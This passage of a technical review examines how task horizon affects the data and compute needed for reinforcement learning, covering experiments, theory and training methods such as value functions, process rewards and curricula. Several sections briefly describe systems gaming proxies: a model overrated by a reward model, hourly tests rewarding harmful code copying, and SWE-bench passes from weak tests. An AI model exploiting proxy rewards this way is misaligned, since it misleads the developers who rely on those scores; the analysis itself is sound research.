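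They also doubt that a task has one fixed horizon. They speculate that the horizon depends on how delayed the rewards are for the skill the system is currently learning. It would then grow during training, as the system masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. The discount rate would only set an upper limit. This resembles Cotra's average over fast and slow skills, except that the system learns the skills one after another. Measuring the horizon early in training could therefore underestimate how long it becomes.

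### Later experiments

*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper about training AI agents, cites the digit result as showing that the horizon changes the coefficient "but not the exponent", leaving out the original's qualifier "mostly". It uses the result to support the idea that the number of steps an agent may take should depend on how competent the agent is.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of scaling in this kind of reinforcement learning, but it does not test the effect of the horizon. Zheng and colleagues trained systems at Google DeepMind on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration. They kept the discount rate at 0.999, which corresponds to an h of about 2,000, and ended each stretch of recorded play after 16 steps.

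Measured exponents can differ between studies of the same game. Zheng's team found that the best network size for StarPilot grows with compute to the power 0.44, while Hilton and colleagues had found 0.65 for the easy version and 0.54 for the hard one. The two teams used different training methods, and Zheng's team tuned its settings separately for different compute budgets. These differences of 0.1 to 0.2 are about as large as the change in exponent between h = 1 and h = 256 in the digit task, so small experiments of this kind can't yet show that the exponent is independent of the horizon.

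In Craftax, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger again by 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the system first learned to fight, then partly abandoned fighting while it learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing a skill takes less capacity than adding one, so the smaller network would have benefited from having seen more data for the same compute. They doubt that a single scaling law fits every task. A single multiplier for the horizon may also not describe a whole training run if what the system is learning changes partway through.

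*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) varied the horizon in a task where each step depends on the one before. The task is a "combination lock" with between 256 and 4,096 positions. The right action at each position moves the system forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. The paper compared two versions of a method that learns to predict future reward from recorded attempts. One version bases each prediction on its own prediction for the next step, so errors can build up from step to step. The other looks 64 steps ahead each time, so errors pass through far fewer predictions. As the lock got longer, the one-step version deteriorated faster, and its prediction errors were larger at positions further from the end.

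This shows that a longer horizon can do harm other than adding random noise. Extra data averages out noise, but it may not remove errors that build up along a chain. However, Park and colleagues did not measure how much data each lock requires. A longer lock also has more correct actions to memorise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of having more to learn.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a new measurement in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They used two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, with attempts of 5, 25 or 200 steps and a single score at the end of each attempt. They measured the gradient noise scale, which is the batch size, counted in attempts, at which the random error in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. A higher noise scale means each update needs a larger batch.

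| Task | 5 steps | 25 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, noise scale in attempts | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| Pendulum, the same in steps | 65 | about 11,000 | about 107,000 |
| Runner, noise scale in attempts | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |
| Runner, the same in steps | 720 | about 49,000 | about 806,000 |

In Cotra's formula, the number of attempts needed stays the same when each attempt gets longer. Here, making attempts 40 times longer raised the noise scale, counted in attempts, 41-fold for the pendulum and 28-fold for the runner. Counted in steps, it rose more than a thousandfold in both tasks, close to the square of the increase in horizon. The growth was also very uneven, and for the pendulum nearly all the increase in the number of attempts came between horizons of 5 and 25 steps.

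That is evidence against simple proportionality, but it does not mean that total data grows with the square of the horizon. The noise scale describes a single update, and Wei and colleagues did not measure how much data it took to reach a fixed level of skill at each length. Lengthening an attempt also changes the task somewhat, since a pendulum may need more than five steps to swing up. Some of the growth probably comes from the algorithm rather than the horizon, because the measurements used a method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit. In the running task, methods with a critic, a second network that helps judge individual actions, usually had less noise.

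The team also trained language models on mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments) and on computer tasks of up to 65,536 tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of horizon length.

Other recent papers on language models analyze gradient noise but don't measure how much data a longer horizon requires, and their conclusions differ. In *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), one source of noise builds up like a random walk, so its variance is roughly proportional to the length of a response. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that when an agent acts over many steps, the variance in final rewards that follow the same action can grow exponentially. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) argues against looking for a multiplier that depends only on the horizon, because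 the noise also depends on how different actions' contributions are correlated, on the baseline, and on which sequences of actions the system tends to produce. If so, two tasks of the same length could need very different amounts of data.

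## When do long horizons cost more, or less, than proportion suggests?

Theorists have proved that, depending on the task, a longer horizon can exponentially increase the number of attempts a learner needs or barely change it. Much of the difference comes from what the learner can find out from a failed attempt.

### A lock with one right combination

The standard bad case is a combination lock. A learner makes H choices in a row, each among A options, and gets a reward only if every choice is right. If all failures look alike, the learner can only guess among the A^H possible sequences, and random guessing takes A^H attempts on average. The table gives the numbers for two options per choice.

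| Choices in the lock, H | Average attempts, 2^H | Total choices made |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 21 million |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 32 billion |

The longest lock takes three million times as much experience as the shortest, whereas growth in proportion to the horizon would make it only three times as much. Keeping a list of failed combinations only halves the experience needed. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that no method avoids this growth in general. For any learning algorithm, some task of H steps will require about A^H/2 attempts for an even chance of finding the best sequence.

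A small change makes the lock easy. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a right choice moves the learner to the next position and a wrong one ends the attempt. A learner that explores at random, without adapting, still has to guess all H choices in a single attempt, but one that keeps track of where each attempt ended can work out the combination position by position. With two options per position, this learner makes at most one mistake at each, so it opens the 30-position lock within 31 attempts and fewer than 500 choices. Random exploration can also become practical if the learner practises on shorter locks first. *TorsionNet* (2020) estimates that this reduces the exploration needed to roughly A × H³.

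The hard version of the lock resembles training a language model with a single score at the end of a long task. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that took more than 12 million attempts to produce one success. Until the first success, every attempt earns the same reward of zero, so training has nothing to reinforce.

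### Horizon-free learning

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to H, even in small tasks where the total reward stays the same size. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. The number of episodes need only grow with a power of the logarithm of H, which is very slow. Their proof makes these assumptions:

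- The task has a limited number of situations, or states, S, and a limited number of actions, A, so a learner can keep a table of what each action does in each state.
- The rules that determine what happens next are the same at every step.
- Rewards are never negative, and they add up to at most 1 per episode.
- The goal is to get within a fixed amount ε of the best achievable total.

This is possible because a longer episode also supplies more data. Each step shows what one action does in one state, and the learner can use that whenever the state recurs. Wang and colleagues' algorithm stores these observations and uses them to simulate how other strategies would have done. It runs new episodes only when the stored data are likely to run out.

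Their algorithm needs an impractical amount of computation. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one and also reduced the number of episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

SA/ε² + S²A/ε.

The first term matches the minimum for a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action and gets a reward. With 10 states, 4 actions and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives 16,000 + 8,000 = 24,000 episodes, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

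But each episode still has H steps. In this example, total experience rises in proportion to the horizon, from 2.4 million steps to 240 million. So "horizon-free" results support Cotra's assumption of proportionality, at least for tasks that satisfy the conditions above.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, removed even the logarithm of H, but their guarantee has a second term of S⁸A³/ε, which comes to about 130 billion episodes in the same example. Their result matters for the theory, but the earlier guarantee is more useful unless the horizon is astronomically long.

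If the rules can differ at each of an episode's H steps, a learner has H sets of rules to discover. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of episodes must then grow in proportion to H, so total experience grows with H².

The number of episodes needed also depends on how rewards are scaled. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) found that it grows with H². Much of the conflict with the horizon-free results disappears once the rewards are on the same scale. If each step can earn up to 1, the total can reach H, so a fixed error ε becomes a smaller fraction of the total as H grows. The number of episodes is proportional to 1/ε², so an error that is H times smaller relative to the total takes H² times as many episodes. A company that wants to come within 1 percent of the best possible ten-year profit therefore has an easier learning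 problem than one that wants to come within a fixed sum of money.

The number of states may also grow with the horizon. The lock with visible positions has H + 2 states, so a longer lock needs more episodes even under the horizon-free formula. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, which makes a table of states useless. Theorists have extended the results to larger problems by assuming some structure. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) allows infinitely many states if a fixed number of features describes how they behave. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) covers more general models, but leaves open how to do the computation efficiently.

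A learner may also see only the total score for an episode, without knowing what each step contributed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that is guaranteed to need a number of episodes that grows at most with H³, though a better algorithm might need fewer. Seeing only the total can make a task require many episodes even when the horizon is short. The paper constructs a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. If the learner could see the reward for each step, it would grow only with the square of the number of features.

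### How far ahead a learner has to look

Most practical algorithms explore largely at random, which fails badly on a combination lock, yet they learn to play many games. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this with a quantity they also call the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps a learner must search exhaustively before random play is enough to identify the best action.

They define it using a simple algorithm. At the first step of the task, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and finishes each attempt with random ones. It makes m attempts for each sequence, finds the sequence with the highest average reward, and keeps its first action. Then it repeats the process at the second step, and so on. There are H steps to settle, A^k sequences to try at each, m attempts per sequence and H steps per attempt, so the total experience is

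H × A^k × m × H = H² × A^E, where E = k + log_A(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest E that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best strategy. It is an exponent, so raising it by one multiplies the experience needed by A. In Cotra's formula, by contrast, doubling the horizon doubles the training compute.

Suppose each attempt at the 30-position lock ends with a reward equal to the number of right choices before the first mistake. The right first choice always earns at least 1 and the wrong one always earns 0, whatever follows. One attempt per option is enough to tell them apart, so E is 1 and the algorithm needs 30² × 2 = 1,800 choices. Without partial credit, random play hardly ever opens the lock, even after the right first choice, and E is close to 30. Both locks give their reward only at the end, so the delay can't explain the difference.

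To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 short game environments, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps and no randomness. In 104 of them, the action that does best when random play follows is also the best action overall. They then ran two standard algorithms for five million steps: PPO, a policy gradient method, and DQN, which learns to predict the future reward of each action. PPO found the best strategy in 80 of those 104 environments and in 15 of the other 51. The table shows how well different measures predicted whether each algorithm would succeed and, where it did, which environments required more experience.

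| Basis of the prediction | PPO, success predicted | PPO, rank correlation | DQN, success predicted | DQN, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw's effective horizon | 86% | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 |
| Worst case for the full episode length | 63% | 0.24 | 76% | 0.15 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 72% | 0.35 | 85% | 0.27 |
| Always predicting success | 61% | – | 75% | – |

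The effective horizon was clearly the best predictor of PPO's performance. For DQN, it was barely better than an older measure at predicting success, though much better at ranking environments. The percentages somewhat overstate accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off between success and failure that best fitted the same environments they used to measure it.

The formula is less reliable for absolute amounts of experience, where it was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, E is at most 10.2, which implies up to about 180 million steps of experience, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. Even so, the formula is far closer than the worst-case figure of about 10²⁵ steps.

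A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness by giving the game a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action at each step. A new algorithm based on the same idea solved 85 percent of the environments that PPO and DQN both solved, and none that both failed to solve.

This quantity is no easier to use in a forecast than Cotra's. Calculating it requires a complete map of the task, which nobody has for scientific research or running a company. It also doesn't account for generalisation, a learner's ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones.

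### Starting from a pretrained model

In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random play with a policy that had already learned from human play or a similar game. This changed the effective horizon, which predicted well how much the head start would change the amount of experience PPO needed. Large language models have a similar head start, because pretraining on text makes sensible next steps much more likely than senseless ones.

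In the lock example, suppose a model makes each of H choices correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. It then needs 1/p^H attempts on average to succeed once, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with H.

| Choices, H | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | about 23,000 | 2.7 |
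| 10,000 | more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁴³ | about 22,000 |

The growth is still exponential, but with a good model it only becomes noticeable when the task is long. At p = 0.999, total experience is nearly proportional to the horizon up to a few hundred choices, and then it rises steeply. On real tasks the growth is usually slower than this, because an agent can notice and correct mistakes.

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified language model that is scored once per complete answer. If the pretrained model already gives the right answer with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows with 1/α. Apart from logarithmic factors, the length of the answer affects this number only through α. When α is reasonably large, longer answers take more compute mainly because each attempt is longer, much as Cotra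 assumed. When the model does no better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with length, so the number of attempts grows exponentially, as in the lock. They also prove that scoring every token can avoid this exponential growth.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that with better exploration an algorithm can learn from few scored answers even when the pretrained model has poor coverage, which roughly means that it rarely produces good answers by chance. But the algorithm may still have to generate a huge number of answers, and the unscored ones also count toward an estimate of training compute like Cotra's.

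Experiments also suggest that the starting probability matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers first made a target answer more or less likely, then trained the models with a reward only for producing it. Models that had already seen the answer learned quickly, while the unmodified model and those trained away from the answer never did. In a similar test with a full chain of reasoning, prepared models reached about 85 percent exact matches, while the unmodified one stalled near 10 percent.

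If a model sometimes succeeds at a long task, a single final score can be enough to train it. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was trained on final scores from only 90 tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that use simulated apps, and reached the top of the leaderboard at the time. The training worked by encouraging enough exploration to produce informative differences between outcomes, and by keeping the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This is consistent with the 12 million failed attempts in the other simulated task, which provided no such differences to learn from.

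It is unclear how quickly the chance of success falls as real tasks get longer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some reason for optimism. It proves that next-word prediction can give a model good coverage, meaning a reasonable chance of producing a good answer, without needing more training examples for longer answers. In a simplified setting, the standard training method doesn't achieve this, but a modified version that rescales each update does. The proof assumes that good answers appear reasonably often in the training data. That is plausible for programming and school mathematics, where people have published many complete solutions. It is much less certain for a multi-year research programme or business strategy, because the written record usually leaves out many of the decisions behind the result.

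## How can training avoid waiting for long-term results?

Cotra's report lists ways to train a model for long tasks without waiting for long-term results. Most use earlier evidence in place of the late result. A month-long software project shows how much this can save and how it can go wrong.

Suppose the project takes 160 working hours. If the customer judges only the finished product, each project provides feedback once. Cotra suggests faster signals for code: whether it runs, whether it passes unit tests (small automatic checks), how reviewers rate it, and what edits a human collaborator suggests. If the work is tested and reviewed every hour, each project provides feedback 160 times before the customer judges it.

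| | Judged at the end | Judged every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per project | 1 | 160, plus the final one |
| Horizon | 160 hours | 1 hour |
| Projects needed for 10,000 verdicts | 10,000 | about 63 |
| Hours of work needed | 1.6 million | 10,000 |

The real saving is smaller because verdicts on the same project are correlated. A poor choice of database in the first week affects many later hours of work, so 160 verdicts on one project provide less information than one verdict on each of 160 projects.

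The hourly verdicts will catch a crash or a wrong calculation. They can easily miss a design that makes next month's features hard to add, a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, or a security hole that no test covers. Suppose copying a block of code instead of reusing it properly saves five minutes every hour and passes every test, but each copy adds ten minutes of repairs at the end. Over the project, copying saves 13 hours and adds 27 hours of repairs. The hourly score still favours copying, so collecting more hourly verdicts would only reinforce the habit.

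### Learning from existing records

Pretraining on text avoids the wait because the text already contains the results. In a company's history, a decision and its consequences may be only a few pages apart. If a project's code, reviews and discussions come to 200,000 tokens, predicting them gives the model 200,000 scores, while completing the project gives it one. But the model learns to predict what people wrote, including their common mistakes, and gets no signal about whether its own code would work.

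Imitation learning uses a narrower set of records, the work of experts. Cotra suggests training a model to produce behaviour that is hard to distinguish from an expert's. The experts have already learned from years of results, so training the model doesn't require waiting for those results again.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train an AI agent to reproduce machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible. Instead, they collected thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and filtered them for quality. The attempts were too long for their model to process at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping segments and put the task and the paper at the start of each. Imitating these segments raised the model's average score on PaperBench, a 20-paper test,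 from 38.6 to 55.9 percent. The model also worked for longer, taking 733 turns per attempt instead of 115.

Further training brought the system's score to 62.6, still below the 69.8 of the model it had imitated. Imitation alone does little to make a system surpass its teacher, and it gives little practice in recovering from mistakes the teacher doesn't make. On-policy distillation partly addresses this by having the student make its own attempts while a teacher model gives feedback on each word. According to *What and When to Distill* (2026), researchers who combined this method with reinforcement learning had mostly tested the combination on simple reasoning problems, not on long tasks with many turns.

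### Predicting the result

A value function is a network that estimates future reward from the current state. A chess player does something similar when she judges that a position is winning. If the estimate rises after a move, training can credit the move immediately.

The usual way to train a value function without waiting for the end is temporal-difference learning. The network's estimate V for one state moves towards the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state:

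target for V(s(t)) = r(t) + γ × V(s(t+1)).

This also reduces noise, since the target includes randomness from only one step. But any error in the next estimate becomes part of the target. If each step adds a small error e in the same direction and γ is 1, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-step task is wrong by 4,096e. Adding up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate leaves 64 updates in sequence instead of 4,096, which reduces the error to 64e.

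Errors built up this way in the combination lock that Park and colleagues tested. The one-step and 64-step versions had similar errors when measured against their own targets, so an engineer who watched only the training error wouldn't have noticed the build-up.

Park and colleagues' main experiments used four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes into place, two versions of a button puzzle, and guiding a human-shaped robot through a large maze. The systems learned entirely from recorded behaviour, with up to a billion steps per task, about a thousand times more than usual. The researchers tried four standard methods, one of which only imitated the recordings. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the cube task. Performance often levelled off far below 100 percent, however much data the researchers added. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but still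 didn't master them.

The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects when trained on recordings made in the same way, so the recordings probably contained what the systems needed to learn. Cotra's formula assumes that more data will eventually overcome a longer horizon. With these methods, it didn't within the range that Park and colleagues tested.

Using several actual rewards before each estimate improved results on many of the tasks, with the same networks and data. However, those rewards reflect the recorded behaviour, including its mistakes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this technique assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

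A reward model predicts how a person would judge a piece of work, rather than its eventual result. Cotra thought this would be especially useful if recognising good work takes a much smaller network than producing it. Under her scaling rule, a reward model a thousand times smaller needs about 250 times fewer examples. People could judge enough work to train the reward model, which could then score the far larger number of attempts needed to train the main system. However, the main system may learn to produce work that the reward model overrates, particularly if that work is unlike anything people judged.

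### Scoring the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are easy to collect when a computer can check the answer, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit if they measure the wrong thing.

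Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process and outcome rewards on school mathematics problems. They trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on five rewards, keeping the other settings the same. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

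| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 problems | Logically valid reasoning, 45 problems | Average difference in length from the reference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |

The model trained on process rewards alone got ten percentage points more answers right than the one trained on outcomes, a difference too large to be luck in the choice of test problems. But in Palandye and colleagues' measurements, its reasoning was the least valid and strayed furthest from the reference length, which contradicts their summary's claim that process rewards improved the reasoning. They suggest that scoring each step separately encourages a model to write too many steps, which are plausible individually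 but inconsistent together. Adding a 10 percent weight on the final answer seems to have largely fixed this, although the validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 problems.

The experiment provides little evidence about long tasks, since the reference solutions had at most 11 steps. It also relied on a correct solution to every problem, which nobody has for a new research project. The last step of a reference solution usually produces the answer, so even the process reward probably included some information about the outcome.

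Useful process rewards, which score individual steps of reasoning, may be hard to design. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing reasoning into steps, and scored the steps with another language model, with fixed rules, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these helped at any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Any plausible signal it found suited only one kind of problem, such as linear algebra but not logic.

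Another approach is to score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) explains that the usual versions require many restarts from the same point, which is impractical for a physical robot because its surroundings can't be reset exactly. Software is easy to restart, but the scoring still takes a lot of work. If the chance of success is about 50 percent, measuring it with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 completions. Doing this at each of the 160 hours in the software project, with half a month of work left on average, would take 8,000 months of work to score one project. A value function can spread this work over many projects, but it reintroduces prediction errors.

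Some recent methods use the final result to estimate how much credit each step deserves. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent writes summaries while it works and cites certain turns as critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives more credit to those that seem to have mattered. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a coarse score for the whole attempt with noisier comparisons of individual steps. It adjusts the mixture for each step based on the probability the model had assigned to its response there. Both methods did better than the alternatives their developers tested. They can reduce the number of attempts needed, but each attempt still has to finish before training can use its result.

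### Starting with short tasks

A curriculum starts with short tasks and gradually lengthens them. This reduces the experience needed for training because the early attempts are shorter and because, by the time it reaches the long tasks, the system succeeds often enough to learn from them. The second reason is usually more important, since there is nothing to reinforce if the system never succeeds.

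In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this by chaining school mathematics problems together, so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on chains of one to five problems, with 200 training steps at each length, and rewarded only the final answer. The full curriculum raised accuracy on four-problem chains from 6.7 to 18.8 percent, and on five-problem chains from 3.6 to 9.8 percent. Training only on single problems, only on five-problem chains, or on a random mixture of lengths did not improve accuracy on the longer chains.

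Training in stages helps because each stage makes success at the next more likely. At first, the model succeeded in about one attempt in 28 at a five-problem chain. After training on chains of up to four problems, it succeeded in about one in 11. Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a curriculum can reduce the growth in the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, a reduction similar to that from rewarding every step.

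Engineers can make the chains any length and check the answers automatically. But each problem comes with instructions for using the previous answer, so the model never has to decide what to work on next. A month of software development comes with no such instructions, and a shorter project may not include the decisions that make a long one difficult.

After imitation, the KLong team trained the model under a time limit that they raised in stages. They stopped each attempt at the limit and had another model score the unfinished code against a detailed checklist. This training added 6.7 points to the PaperBench score, compared with 17.3 from imitating the segments. Stopping an attempt early biases the score towards work that shows results quickly and against preparation that would have helped later.

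*Elastic Horizon* automatically adjusts the limit on an agent's steps during training. In two tests of agents that use software tools, allowing more steps stopped helping beyond a certain number, which differed between tasks. Raising the limit further mainly adds computation.

### Dividing a task into sub-goals

Sub-goals give a system something to reach before the end. Park and colleagues trained one part of their system to choose a state to aim for a few steps ahead, and another part to get there. In the simplest version, both parts only imitated the recordings. Even this made some progress on the cube task, where methods without sub-goals had failed completely. Their own method, SHARSA, generates several possible sub-goals and picks the one with the highest estimated value. SHARSA and a close variant did best overall, and were the only methods tested that made meaningful progress on all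 four tasks. But no method mastered all four, even with a billion steps of data. Park and colleagues note that using two levels reduces the build-up of errors but doesn't remove it.

At Google DeepMind, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used written sub-goals to train agents that operate websites. To find where a college is, for example, an agent might first have to find its name on one page and then search for it on a map. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, wrote the sub-goals and checked whether the agent had reached them. A second network learned to estimate progress P, from 0 to 1, and training added a bonus for each step that increased it:

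bonus = α × [P(next state) − P(present state)].

Over an attempt, these bonuses add up to α × [P(last state) − P(first state)]. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by opening and closing the same menu, whereas a fixed reward for every opening would let it keep collecting reward this way. Strictly, such bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged only if the measure of progress stays fixed, and Wang and colleagues kept updating theirs.

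On 165 test tasks, a 12-billion-parameter model succeeded 30.9 percent of the time after imitation alone, 35.1 percent after an earlier reinforcement learning method called WebRL, and 43.0 percent with the progress bonuses. The gap between the last two is only about 13 tasks, so some of it may be luck. The sub-goals were useful but imperfect evidence of success. About a fifth of the attempts that reached every sub-goal still failed, and about two-fifths of the successful attempts skipped at least one. An agent rewarded only for reaching sub-goals would therefore have learned to avoid some routes that work.

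Choosing sub-goals is often the hardest part of a long task. A system that learns to prove short lemmas may never learn which lemmas are worth proving if someone else always picks them. *HiMAC* (2026) tries to teach both skills by alternately training a planner and an executor, but training the planner still requires evidence of whether its plans were good.

Cotra also suggested building long reasoning out of short steps. To decide whether to sell her company, a founder might compare the offer with the firm's likely value, then estimate how many more users it would need to be worth more. A model could learn each kind of step separately, combine thousands of them into a slow, careful decision, and then learn to reach the same decision directly. This replaces years of waiting with more computation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, works in a similar way. It searches through many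 possible moves, then trains its network to predict what the search found. But AlphaZero also learned from the results of millions of finished games, which could correct its mistakes. The founder has no comparable source of results, so mistaken assumptions in her steps would carry over into the trained model.

### Choosing work with a shorter wait

Cotra noted that some valuable work already comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a new company for a few days and decides whether to invest, and doctors and lawyers often advise on one problem at a time. The work is short, but its results may still take years to appear. With historical records, a model could assess a company as it was ten years ago and be graded immediately on how the company did, provided its pretraining data didn't reveal the outcome. The lessons from old cases might also be out of date.

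In other cases, the agent acts only at the beginning, and the consequences follow without its involvement. If a simulator can work out those consequences with little computation, getting a result from ten simulated years later may take little more computation than running the agent for its first hour. Cotra's formula mainly counts the computation used by the model itself, so this would greatly shorten the effective horizon. Without a good simulator, running the agent only at the beginning still saves computation, but someone has to wait ten years for the result.

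Cotra expected engineers to combine these approaches. They might start with work whose natural horizon is hours or days, train most of the skills on five-minute tasks, and use human feedback for much of the rest. People could then handle whatever the model still did badly. She thought this would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

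### Can early evidence replace the real result?

The main objection to these methods is that early signals are proxies, so a system trained on them may learn to score higher without getting better at the real task, or even while getting worse at it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data. It also warns that developers may not notice such errors if the training signals and evaluation tests are based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. The KLong team took one precaution against this by training with a different judge from the one PaperBench officially uses, but both judges are language models that grade against similar checklists, so they could still miss the same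 errors.

Many long tasks give an informed judge good early evidence of how they will turn out. An experienced engineer can often tell in the first week that a design will cause trouble, and a doctor can recognise a dangerous treatment before the patient gets worse. Cotra argues that human feedback can stand in for long-term results if the people giving it understand which immediate actions tend to lead to those results.

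That understanding itself came from long-term results. In ordinary software, engineers have learned from decades of finished projects, and a model can benefit from their experience without repeating it. Such experience helps much less in a new field of research or an unfamiliar kind of business, where even the best judges have seen few results. It also helps less as a system's work becomes less like the human work the judges learned from.

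Developers can check a proxy by also collecting some final results. The 63 software projects in the example would provide 63 customer verdicts without extra work, enough to reveal a habit that ruins most projects. Detecting a subtler problem takes far more projects. If copying code lowers the chance that a customer accepts the product from 60 to 50 percent, developers need about 200 finished projects with copied code and 200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Those 400 projects would take 64,000 hours of work, more than six times the hours needed for the 10,000 hourly verdicts but a twenty-fifth of the hours needed to rely on final verdicts alone.

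## What do recent language models show about horizon and compute?

Companies now train many language models in a final stage of reinforcement learning on long problems, often giving each episode a single pass-or-fail score. Longer episodes require more computation per score. If a skill takes a fixed number of scores to learn, training compute grows in proportion to episode length, as Cotra assumed. Measurements of the length of tasks that the finished models can complete provide a second, much rougher check on her assumption.

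### One bit per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, whether the episode took a minute or a month. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 at p = 0.5 and only 0.08 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, because the result is then rarely a surprise.

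Next-word prediction provides far more information to learn from than reinforcement learning (RL) does. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A model that chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from each one. Because most text is fairly predictable, Ord estimates that the figure is about 3 bits per token for most of training.

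Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, so that generating a token and learning from it takes roughly 10¹² FLOP.

| Training signal | Tokens per bit | FLOP per bit | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, 3 bits per token | 0.33 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Pass or fail after 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 3,000 |
| Pass or fail after 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 3,000,000 |

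The last two rows assume a pass rate of 50 percent. At 1 percent, each bit costs about 12 times as much.

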